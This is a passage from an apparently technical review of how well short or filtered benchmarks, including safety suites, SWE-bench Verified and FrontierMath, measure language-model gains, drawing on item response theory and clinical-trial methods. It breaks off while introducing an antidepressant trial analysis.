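They also use IRT to fill in the answers that the model never gave. The anchors provide an estimate of the model's abilities, and the item parameters then give its chance of passing every other item:

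estimated score = (passes on tested items + sum of predicted chances on untested items) / N

Their best method used 100 items to estimate the MMLU accuracy of newly released models, with an average error of 1.9 points. A plain random sample of 100 items would miss by about 3.8 points on average for a model that scores 65%.

With 100 of MMLU's 14,042 items, less than 1% of the estimated score comes directly from observed answers. The rest is predicted from how earlier models behaved. If training improved a model only on a kind of item missing from the 100, the estimated gain would be zero. If it improved the model mainly on the tested items, perhaps because they had leaked into the training data, the formula would also predict gains on thousands of items where the model hadn't improved.

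### metabench and its single factor

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, used far more models. They took the results of more than 5,000 models from an earlier version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six benchmarks and 28,632 items. They first removed items that over 95% of the models passed, items whose results barely varied, and items whose results had almost no correlation with the total score. Then they drew 10,000 random subsets of each benchmark, used regression to predict the full score from each subset's score, and kept the subset that predicted best, which left 350 items per benchmark. Finally, they fitted a separate IRT model with a single ability to each benchmark and kept the items that gave the most information across the whole range of ability.

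The finished test has 858 items, about 3% of the original. It reproduces the score on each benchmark with a root mean square error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) of 1.24 points, and the average of all six with an error of 0.58. On every benchmark, it did better than the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size. But the random subsets were also quite accurate. Even with 200 items or fewer, their median error was below 3 points after regression corrected for subsets that were too easy or too hard.

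Kipnis and colleagues report that metabench has about half the error of tinyBenchmarks. They argue that tinyBenchmarks used too few models (395) to fit IRT models with up to 15 abilities, and that clustering can leave parts of the ability range poorly covered. But metabench had more than ten times as many models, so its lower error could come from the method, the extra data, or both. Its test models were a random tenth of the same leaderboard, where many models are related, so a test model probably had close relatives among the models used to build the test. The error could be larger for a new kind of model.

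A factor analysis of the six estimated abilities found one common factor, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the total score. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, which is why a few items can predict scores across all six. As with MMLU, a correlation across models doesn't show how training will change any one model. Training could raise a model's position on the common factor while lowering its score on TruthfulQA, one of the six benchmarks.

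The first filtering step also makes the subset less suited to measuring how training changes a model, because it removes items that nearly all models pass. An item that 96% of models pass is nearly useless for ranking them, but it can reveal damage if a model starts failing it after further training. Kipnis and colleagues built a second version of metabench with no items in common with the first, so that developers who test repeatedly don't adapt to one set of items. But if developers use one version before training and the other after, the measured gain will include the difference between the two versions.

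### Choosing items by information

One way to build a fixed test is to add up each item's Fisher information over all the models in the calibration pool and keep the items with the highest totals. Spagliardi and colleagues call this total Fisher information. This method tends to choose many items that are informative about the same crowded part of the ability range.

Their alternative, marginal Fisher information, builds the test one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Suppose a pool has nine models at ability 0 and one at ability 4, and every item has a discrimination of 2. An item with difficulty 0 has a total information of about 9, and one with difficulty 4 has about 1, so the first method keeps choosing items with difficulty 0. Under the second method, once the test contains one item with difficulty 0, adding another would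 reduce the sum of standard errors by about 11, while adding an item with difficulty 4 would reduce it by about 26, because the first item gives almost no information about the strongest model. A third version takes items in turn from the four quarters of the difficulty range.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used item information to build a short test that would rank models the way people do, so they compared its rankings with those from two public arenas where users vote on answers. Their system, PSN-IRT, uses neural networks to estimate the parameters of an IRT model from the answers of 12 models to 41,871 items. Among the strong models, the 1,000 most informative items gave a rank agreement with the arenas of 0.90 (where 1 is perfect), while both the full collection and a random 1,000 items gave 0.24.

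This large apparent improvement rests on very few models. The published values are consistent with a comparison of seven strong models, which form 21 pairs. If so, the full collection put 13 pairs in the same order as the arenas, and the informative items put 20. With weaker models included, the informative items matched the arenas on only one more pair than the full collection did. The item parameters also came from the models being ranked, so the result doesn't show how well the items would work for a new model.

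Choosing the 400 items with the highest discrimination, meaning those that best tell models apart, also failed. These items separated weak models from strong ones, but the strong models all scored about the same on them. Their scores had a variance of zero to four decimal places, which means a standard deviation below one point. A developer who improved a strong model would see almost no gain on this test.

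### The adaptive loop

A fixed test has to suit every model. In adaptive testing, each model gets items that suit it. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, begin with parameters estimated from earlier models and repeat three steps:

1. Pick the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of ability.
2. Give it to the model and score the answer.
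3. Re-estimate the ability from all the answers so far.

Suppose the estimate starts at 0, with a standard bell-curve prior, and the first item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. If the model passes, the estimate rises to 0.52. If it then fails an item with difficulty 0.5 and the same discrimination, the estimate falls to 0.16. Testing stops after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough. For one model on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, the number of items needed for a chosen precision varied from about 20 early in training to more than 80 midway.

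Hofmann and colleagues estimated the item parameters from 102 models, then followed six other models through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They tested 61 to 94 checkpoints (saved copies) of each model on six benchmarks. The first measure in the table is the distance between a checkpoint's predicted rank and its rank by accuracy on a second benchmark of the same capability. The second is how much the score fluctuates between neighbouring checkpoints, and the third is how steadily it rises during training (1 means it never falls).

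| Method | Items per benchmark | Rank distance (lower is better) | Jumpiness (lower is better) | Steadiness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 0.64 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 0.71 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 | 0.69 |
| metabench | 143 on average | 8.7 | 17.9 | 0.79 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 0.85 |

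The second row uses random items but scores them with IRT. Most of the improvement in rank distance already appears in that row, so it comes from the scoring. The improvement in jumpiness comes mainly from choosing items adaptively. This answers part of an earlier criticism by Madaan and colleagues (2024), who found that IRT-based short tests made results noisier and wrote of a "false promise". Hofmann and colleagues also found that tinyBenchmarks was noisier than a random sample, but they attribute this to fixed sets of items rather than to IRT.

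### Predicting tasks the model hasn't taken

All of these short tests draw on benchmarks that resemble the target. Krumdick and colleagues took on a harder problem, predicting performance on 112 unseen tasks from 16 items, with an average error below 7 points. Their method's advantage is largest when the test has few items. By about 64 items, simpler ways of choosing items for the same IRT model did roughly as well as random selection. Among fixed tests, a separate regression for each target task overtook their method at 1,024 items.

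They also tested the easier problem of predicting a model's accuracy on new items from the same task. With 16 items, the average error was 5.5 points for their method and 8.5 for a simple average adjusted towards the typical model. With 128 items, the errors were 3.4 and 4.1. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because the target accuracy is measured on a limited number of held-out items.

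Items also differ in how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) they use. A long puzzle about a faulty table can use 60 times as many as a short question about world religions. When the researchers divided each item's usefulness by the number of tokens it was expected to use, the total needed to reach a 7-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000. But this also changed the mix of items. The original selection rule often picked intermediate algebra, while the new one favoured question-answering tasks that use fewer tokens. If a developer had trained the model only on algebra, the test built with the new rule might show little of the gain.

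### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied fixed and adaptive item selection to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models at random, estimated the item parameters from the others, and checked how closely the short test's ranking of the ten matched their ranking by full-benchmark score. The table shows the length of the shortest test they tried at which adaptive selection reached a rank correlation of 0.90, and the results of two other methods at that length.

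| Benchmark | Full length | Items needed | Adaptive | Marginal Fisher | Better of two random methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

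Where the method reached the threshold, it used 80% to 99.9% fewer items. These percentages leave out the work of building the short test. For AIR-Bench, Spagliardi and colleagues started from 467,000 responses, so the method saves work overall only if many more models take the short version. Random selection also did as well on AIR-Bench at around 50 items, which is still less than 1% of the benchmark. On HarmBench, careful selection had no benefit.

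On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven kinds of safety, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, but adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. IRT scoring can't fully explain the gap, because random items scored by IRT reached 0.97. The adaptively chosen items must have ranked the models differently from the benchmark as a whole. Each fit estimated parameters for over 11,000 items from only 19 models, so many of the high discriminations were probably due to chance. Forcing marginal Fisher selection to cover all four quarters of the difficulty range raised its result from 0.82 to 0.91, which suggests that the unrestricted version had also picked items from too narrow a range of difficulty.

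Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the stricter target of predicting the full score. They built one fixed 25-item test for each of their three factors, held out a quarter of their models, and used a regression to predict the full score from the short-test results. They also drew random sets with the same number of items from each benchmark and applied the same regression, so any difference between the methods comes from the choice of items.

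| Factor | Error with chosen items | Error with random items | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 24% |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 15% |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 3% |

An error of 0.047 is 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A 25-item test uses under 2% of the suite, whether the items are selected or random. Selecting them reduces the error by 1.5 points on refusal and by almost nothing on contextual harm.

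Adaptive testing showed the same pattern on single benchmarks. With ten items, it reduced the error by 18% to 34% on three of the eight benchmarks. With 50 items, random sampling did at least as well on five of the eight. An evaluator who can run 50 items therefore has little reason to use an adaptive test unless it has been shown to help on that benchmark.

### Reversing a benchmark before averaging

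Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got one of their largest improvements by changing the scoring rather than by selecting items. When they reversed the scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, before averaging, the rank correlation between random 25-item tests and the full set rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

In the ordinary average, OR-Bench-Hard scores partly cancel scores on the benchmarks that reward refusal, so the models' averages end up close together. Given the study's correlations, and with HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard on the same scale, reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores quadruples the variance of the average across models. The noise from using few items stays about the same, so it affects the ranking less.

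But the full ranking has changed too, because the reversed average measures strictness rather than safety. Suppose training raises the pass rate on harmful requests by 30 points and lowers it on harmless ones by 20. If both groups have equal weight, the ordinary average rises by 5 points and the reversed average by 25. The 25-point rise is easier to measure with a short test, but it counts extra refusals of harmless requests as an improvement.

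### Random baselines and stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compared 11 methods for predicting a model's score on a full capability benchmark from a subset of its items, using 19 benchmarks. Most did worse than simply drawing a random set of items and fitting a regression to the results of earlier models. When new models were more accurate than all the earlier ones, none of the existing methods consistently did better than the average score on a random sample of items.

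This can happen with anchors. Suppose 2,000 of 14,000 items are so hard that nearly every earlier model failed them. Because these items have similar pass/fail records, they form one cluster, represented by a single anchor that counts for 14% of the score. A stronger model now passes 40% of them. Its estimated score will be 5.7 points too low if it fails the anchor and 8.6 points too high if it passes.

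Adaptive testing has a similar problem. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no earlier model solved all receive about the same maximum difficulty, and they recommend regularly refitting the item parameters with newer models. Otherwise, the test soon gives a stronger model these items, but their parameters don't show which are harder. This is a problem for developers who want to measure a gain from training, because the trained model is often meant to be better than any model used to fit the parameters.

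*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* measured how far apart two models' full scores must be for a very short test to reliably put them in the right order. With ten items, no method of choosing items could consistently order two models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Ordering models with similar scores often took as many as 250 items, and at that length random sampling was competitive with the other methods. A model often has similar scores before and after a round of safety training, so a very short test may not reliably order the two versions.

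### Recovering a ranking and recovering a gain

Rank correlation is a particularly poor way to detect errors in measured gains. Suppose a full test ranks five models, each before and after training, and the two versions of each model are next to each other in the ranking. A short test that reversed every pair would get all five gains backwards. But each version would move only one place, so the rank correlation would still be 0.94, well above the threshold that Spagliardi and colleagues used.

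Score errors are closer to what we need, but they don't determine the error in a gain either. Suppose a short test has a typical error s both before and after training, and the two errors have a correlation of r. The typical error in the gain is then

s × √(2(1 − r))

In the fixed test of refusal strictness, s is 4.7 points. If the errors before and after training are uncorrelated, the error in the gain is 6.6 points. If their correlation r is 0.9, it is 2.1 points. Using the same items both times raises r, since a set that is too easy before training will probably be too easy afterwards. Training that affects some items much more than others lowers r, and an adaptive test that uses different items the second time may also lower it. A table of score errors across unrelated models is not enough to determine r.

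A proper validation would start with many pairs of models from before and after training, including some where the training did very little. The researchers would keep both models in each pair, and any closely related models, out of the calibration pool. They would run every item on both models several times to measure the full-benchmark gain and separate it from random variation in the answers. They would then use each selection method to choose a short test, with the same length for every method, and estimate the gain from it.

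The most useful results would be the average error in the estimated gain, how often the short test gets the direction of the gain wrong, and whether it consistently understates or overstates gains. The last check matters because priors and regressions pull extreme estimates towards the average. A short test whose estimates were 60% of every true gain would rank training methods perfectly but understate the gain from each.

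The researchers would also need to compare the short test with sensible baselines, such as assuming that the score stays the same after training. If training typically raises scores by about 3 points, that assumption predicts the new score to within about 3 points without testing the new model. A short test with a 3-point error therefore adds nothing here, even if it predicts the scores of unrelated models very well.

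The other obvious baseline is a fixed random set. Suppose training turns 8% of items from fails into passes and 5% from passes into fails, for a gain of 3 points. It takes about 570 random items to measure that gain with a standard error of 1.5 points, which puts it two standard errors above zero. A carefully chosen set might need fewer, but a study would have to show that the gain it measures matches the gain on the full benchmark. Choosing only the items that change most would produce a clear gain from very few items but greatly overstate its size.

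### Fluid Benchmarking's training runs

Hofmann and colleagues came closest to such a test for capability, because they followed the same models through training while the other studies compared separate models. The reduction in jumps in scores between neighbouring checkpoints is relevant evidence, since such jumps make small gains hard to detect.

Their measures don't check whether the gains are right, however. For n checkpoints with scores x₁ to xₙ, jumpiness is

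n/(n − 1) × (sum of the absolute changes between neighbouring checkpoints) / |xₙ − x₁|

Suppose a model's full-benchmark scores at five checkpoints are 40, 50, 60, 58 and 56, so it improves and then gets slightly worse. A short test gives 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, which misses the decline. Jumpiness is 1.88 for the full benchmark and 1.25 for the short test, and steadiness is 0.6 and 1, respectively. The short test does better on both measures because its scores rise smoothly.

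In one of their examples, accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed roughly flat over the last 30% of a model's pretraining, while ability estimated with Fluid Benchmarking kept rising. The adaptive test may have detected real progress on hard items that the random sample was too noisy to show, or the ability scale may have magnified very small changes near the top. We would need full-benchmark results for the same checkpoints, or outside evidence of progress, to decide between these explanations.

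The rank-distance measure uses outside evidence because it compares the short test with a second benchmark. But it measures where a checkpoint ranks among many others, so a short test can do well on it and still get the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints wrong. Hofmann and colleagues also found that their method did better than full-benchmark accuracy on their measures. If so, reproducing the full benchmark's gain may be the wrong aim, but other evidence must then show that the gain their method measures is more accurate.

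Their data may already allow the missing comparison. They collected over 13 million answers, about as many as running every item of all six benchmarks on every checkpoint would produce. Someone could choose pairs of checkpoints, convert the estimated abilities into predicted full scores, and compare the predicted gains with the real ones. The result would apply to pretraining, where gains are often large and broad. It would be weak evidence about safety training, which can raise some scores while lowering others, because the calibration pool contained no models that had gone through later stages of training.

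For safety, the closest equivalent is Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a prompt that made models more cautious. They estimated each model's ability from a 40-item test, compared the result with an earlier estimate, and flagged any shift too large to come from the test confusing two similar models. This tests for a known change within one model, but the typical shift was large, and the aim was to detect a change rather than measure its size. None of these studies has checked whether a short safety test recovers the gain from actual safety training.

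## Removing faulty items and selecting hard ones

Benchmark makers remove faulty items. They also often choose items that current models fail, so that the benchmark stays useful for longer. Either practice can change a model's measured capability by more than the difference between one version of the model and the next.

If 20% of a benchmark's items are impossible to pass, a model that passes half of the sound items scores 40%, and one that passes 70% of them scores 56%. Removing the impossible items raises both scores and widens the gap from 16 points to 20, but the ranking stays the same. The effect of removing real faulty items is harder to work out, because some models pass them.

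### SWE-bench and its Verified subset

In SWE-bench, a model gets a real bug report and the program's code, and has to fix the bug. It passes if its fix passes hidden tests, which were mostly written for the developers' own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which a user complains that the program ignores a setting. To pass, a fix must produce a warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the model can't see.

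OpenAI asked 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, using the Agentless scaffold (software that lets a model work with tools), solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the Verified subset. The model and scaffold were the same in both cases, so the score doubled because the tasks were different.

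Some of the removed tasks were solvable. If the 1,699 tasks were typical of the whole benchmark, the two scores imply that GPT-4o solved about 8% of the removed ones, since 31.7% of 33.2 plus 68.3% of 8 is about 16. OpenAI says that the filter was probably overzealous, which is likely because an objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task. If each reviewer wrongly objected to one sound task in five, and they erred independently, about half of the sound tasks would be removed.

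The Verified tasks also tend to be easier. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the Verified ones. OpenAI argues that this explains only part of the rise, because scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length. That is good evidence, but the length bands are wide, and the tasks kept in each band may have been the easier ones.

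The filtering also affects measured gains. If a new model scores 10 points higher on the kept tasks but still solves 8% of the removed ones, it gains only about 3 points on the original mixture.

### Auditing the failures

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that a correct repair didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

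That rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because faulty tasks are concentrated among those a strong model fails. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, and a strong model fails 10% of all the tasks. Half of its failures are then on impossible tasks. OpenAI's audit found faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks, which is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't check the other 362 in this audit. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks, had earlier inspected 40 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and judged 14 invalid, which suggested an error rate of about 6% for the whole set. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the institute now marks the benchmark as flawed and runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems.

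If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered when the developers had added it. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original repairs or task details from memory.

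Removing faulty items can therefore change rankings. If two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks, they tie at 80%. But if the first solved 31 of the 82 flawed tasks from memory and the second solved none of them, removing those tasks leaves the first with 369 out of 418 (88%) and the second with 400 out of 418 (96%).

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

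The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%, which is surprising given these figures. A model that passed only sound tasks would score at most 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers', so the top model must have passed many broken ones. Some broken tasks have lax tests that let incomplete repairs through, but this was the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading instructions. It may have memorized the original code or inferred the developers' habits, or the tasks may have been less broken than the label suggests. We can't tell from the overall score whether removing the broken tasks would raise it, lower it, or leave it unchanged, as would happen if the model passed broken and sound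 tasks equally often.

### FrontierMath before and after correction

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts, with the hardest in a group called Tier 4. Second reviewers once checked a random sample of the problems for Epoch AI and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Unlike the SWE-bench Verified figure, this one covers the whole benchmark. The earlier sample was random and should have given roughly the right rate, so the second reviewers must have missed most of the errors or defined errors more narrowly.

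Epoch removed seven of the 50 problems in Tier 4, and 12 of the remaining 43 are corrected versions. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50, none of them among the seven removed, the removals alone would raise its score from 40% to 46.5%.

Corrections can also help some models more than others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two earlier fixes from January 2026, when scores were based on 48 private problems, so each was worth about 2 points. One fix corrected the grading of a problem that five configurations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 turned out to have answered correctly. The other corrected a problem statement. Epoch reran that problem on every model with a score above 10%, and only two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. Those two could gain up to 4 points from the fixes, while a model that failed both problems gained nothing.

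Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that scores rose for all models after the June correction and that rankings stayed broadly the same. This account is secondhand, but we would expect these results if most of the errors had made problems impossible for every model.

### Finding faulty items from response patterns

Reviewing every item by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to find suspicious items from the response matrix. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If the average captures everything about a model's ability, the one-parameter IRT model must hold, and no two items should be negatively correlated across models.

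The researchers calculate each item's average tetrachoric correlation with all the others. This correlation assumes that a model passes an item when some continuous trait is above a threshold, and it estimates how strongly the traits behind two items are related. The researchers took the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks and had them checked, mostly by specialists. The method did best on a benchmark where 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. It worked better with more models and more varied ones, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

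The reviewers found many kinds of fault. Some medical questions referred to a picture that wasn't there. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread a seven as a similar-looking three, which removed the correct option. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the automatic grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. Most good models score very highly on GSM8K, so a few items can decide their order. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised.

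Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 20,986 items with 114 models. Most of the items ask which of several answers is better, and the rest are multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. Their IRT model has four parameters:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The new parameter d is the pass rate that an extremely able model would reach. It should be near 1 on a sound item. If the answer key is wrong, strong models choose the better answer and are marked wrong, so the pass rate falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the item if the second fit explains the responses better.

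Land and Bikel flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong answer key, excluding items with no clear best answer. If those items also count as faulty, 81% of all 874 were faulty, compared with 3% of the items they didn't flag. Simply counting how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key reached 91.5% on the same top-200 measure. The reference judgements came from GPT-5.4, not human experts, and were based on arguments from other models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models used to rank the items hardly changed the ranking, but strong models may share the same mistakes. When Land and Bikel read the top items themselves, they confirmed many faults but thought GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a key when neither answer was clearly better.

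Many of the errors came from mechanical rules for building items. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked correct is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. The model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the answer key on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the answer keys, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Either way, removing the faulty items would lower its score relative to the other models.

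### When a second ability looks like a fault

Negative correlations can also occur between two perfectly good items. Truong and colleagues show that if items depend on several abilities, the covariance between items j and k has approximately the sign of

λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

where λ lists an item's discriminations and Σ contains the variances and covariances of the abilities. If a tendency to refuse has a discrimination of +1 on a harmful request and −1 on a harmless one, and nothing else matters, the result is negative. Neither item has anything wrong with it.

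Suppose a suite has 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that look harmful. Items of the same kind correlate at 0.3, and items of different kinds at −0.2. The average correlation with the rest of the suite is then about +0.20 for a harmful request and −0.10 for a harmless one, so a check that flags items with low correlations as possibly faulty would flag all 20 harmless requests first. If training raises the score on each harmful request by 20 points and lowers it on each harmless one by 30, the measured gain on the full suite is 10 points. Deleting the flagged items raises the measured gain to 20 points and leaves no items that could reveal over-refusal.

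A human reviewer would probably see that the harmless requests are sound, which is why Truong and colleagues send suspicious items to experts instead of deleting them. Running the check separately on each kind of item would also help, since harmless requests correlate positively with one another, but someone would have to decide how to sort the items into kinds.

Some safety items are both faulty and useful. One item in AIR-Bench asks, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" (a woman) who runs a technology company. Models that misunderstood the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better than models that understood it. The item therefore gives some models credit for a misunderstanding, but it still tests whether a model that understands the request will write a negative stereotype, as intended.

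Land and Bikel dropped 23% of the safety items before fitting, but only 5% of the others, mostly because every model gave the same answer. They also set their ability scale using only items that agreed reasonably well with the rest of their own group. Safety items make up 19.5% of the collection but only 12.4% of the items that set the scale, so "ability" in this audit depends mostly on other skills. Even so, the audit flagged similar shares of the remaining safety items (5.2%) and the others (4.4%). The models were mainly judging other models' answers, so a test of whether they refuse requests themselves could give a different result.

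The choice of models also affects which items look faulty. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six models by performance, ran every item 20 times on each, and flagged items on which the stronger models did worse by more than chance would explain. They flagged 3.8% of GSM8K items with one family of models (Qwen2.5), 8.9% with its successor (Qwen3), and 28.1% with a mixture of families. The items were the same each time, so the number of faulty ones didn't change. Some models may expose more of the faults, but many of the extra flags probably come from differences in what the models are good at or how they write their answers. Hu and colleagues therefore treat a flag as a reason to look at an item, and list specialization and scoring problems among the possible causes.

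### Keeping the items that models fail

To avoid saturation, benchmark developers often test candidate items on current models and keep the ones the models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level questions, used this kind of screening. The screening makes a benchmark harder, but more so for some models than for others.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 items. Model A always passes 300 of them, always fails 300, and passes the other 400 half the time. The makers run A once and keep the 500 items it fails, which are the 300 it always fails and about 200 of those it passes half the time. Model B is as good as A overall, but its strengths are unrelated to A's.

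| Model | Score on the whole bank | Score on the kept items |
|---|---|---|
| A, in the run used for selection | 50% | 0% |
| A, run again | 50% | 20% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| A's successor, with 100 new items mastered | 60% | 40% |
| The same successor, if it also lost 100 old ones | 50% | 40% |

When the makers run A again, its score rises from 0% to 20% although the model hasn't changed. Some of the original failures were bad luck that doesn't repeat, an effect called regression to the mean. B appears to be far ahead of A only because the makers used A to choose the items. If they had used B, A would appear to be ahead.

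Comparing the successor with A's original score of 0% would give a gain of 40 points. Half of this is regression to the mean, and the other half corresponds to a gain of 10 points on the whole bank. The last row is more worrying. This successor has lost as much as it gained, but the items it lost aren't in the benchmark, because A used to pass them. To correct for regression to the mean, the makers should rerun the old models on the finished benchmark and use those scores as the starting point, though this doesn't restore the items that were left out.

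A milder form of this selection is common in multiple-choice tests. Land and Bikel's collection includes versions of GSM8K and MATH whose wrong options come from the mistakes of 50 or more open-source models. Those models are more likely to choose these wrong options than a model that makes different mistakes.

Selecting items that separate models well can also enlarge the score differences between models. Hu and colleagues chose 100 such items from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and added up the score increases from each Qwen3 model to the next stronger one. The total was about six times as large as on the full benchmark, while the ranking was identical. Using the same models to choose the items exaggerates the effect, but the total was still more than three times as large when they used the mixture of model families instead.

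### Too few items at the top

A benchmark can run out of sufficiently hard items even if none are faulty and none were chosen because models failed them. The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's 2026 suite would take a skilled person 16 hours or longer.

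With five tasks, the score of a model whose true chance of success is 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points. A model with a 70% chance on each task will pass all five about one time in six, and a model with a 90% chance about six times in ten, so a perfect score doesn't distinguish them well. A perfect score also doesn't set an upper limit on the length of task the model could complete. If one of the five tasks has a faulty test that rejects correct work, no model can score above 80%.

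## Treatment effects that differ from item to item: evidence from trials

Leaving out easy, faulty or unusual items changes a measured gain only if training affected scores on those items differently from scores on the rest. Researchers in medicine and education have measured this kind of variation in randomized trials, where people are assigned at random to get a treatment or not. The outcome is often a score on a questionnaire or test, so it too is an average over chosen items. Researchers who keep the answers to each item can work out how much the average depends on which items were chosen.

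### The average effect and the deviations

The usual model adds a treatment effect for each item to the one-parameter version of IRT. For a yes-or-no item, it gives the log-odds that a person passes (or reports a symptom) as

log-odds = θ + b + T × (β + ζ)

θ is the person's position on the trait without treatment, and b is now the item's easiness instead of its difficulty. T is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else. The average treatment effect is β, and ζ (zeta) is the item's deviation from it, so the effect on one item is β + ζ. In the model, these deviations follow a bell curve centered on zero, and their standard deviation, σ, is estimated from the data. If β is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, about 95% of items have effects between 0 and 1.

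An item's deviation, ζ, is a form of differential item functioning (DIF) between treated and untreated people. If we credit the treatment with raising everyone's trait by β, a treated and an untreated person at the same trait level still differ by ζ in their log-odds on that item. Because the deviations are assumed to average zero, the model defines the change in the trait as the change on the average item, and a different set of items could have a different average.

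This adds to the uncertainty if we see the items as a sample of those the test could have contained. The standard error of the average effect is then roughly

√(s² + σ²/I)

where s is the standard error for this fixed set of items and I is the number of items. Recruiting more people reduces s but does nothing to the second term.

In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024), Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues used simulation to test the consequences of ignoring the deviations. Doing so hardly biased the estimated average, but when the deviations were large, the reported standard error was about half what it should have been. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025) simulated a treatment that helped on some items and did harm on others, with an average effect of zero across the wider population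 of items. A model that allowed for the deviations wrongly reported an effect in 4.1% to 6.1% of cases, close to the intended 5%.

### Antidepressants on the Hamilton scale

Trials of SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, often measure the drugs' effect with the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. Its standard version rates 17 symptoms, with higher ratings for worse symptoms. Gilbert and colleagues pooled 24 trials that compared SSRIs with a placebo and analysed the 5,313 patients who had ratings after six weeks.

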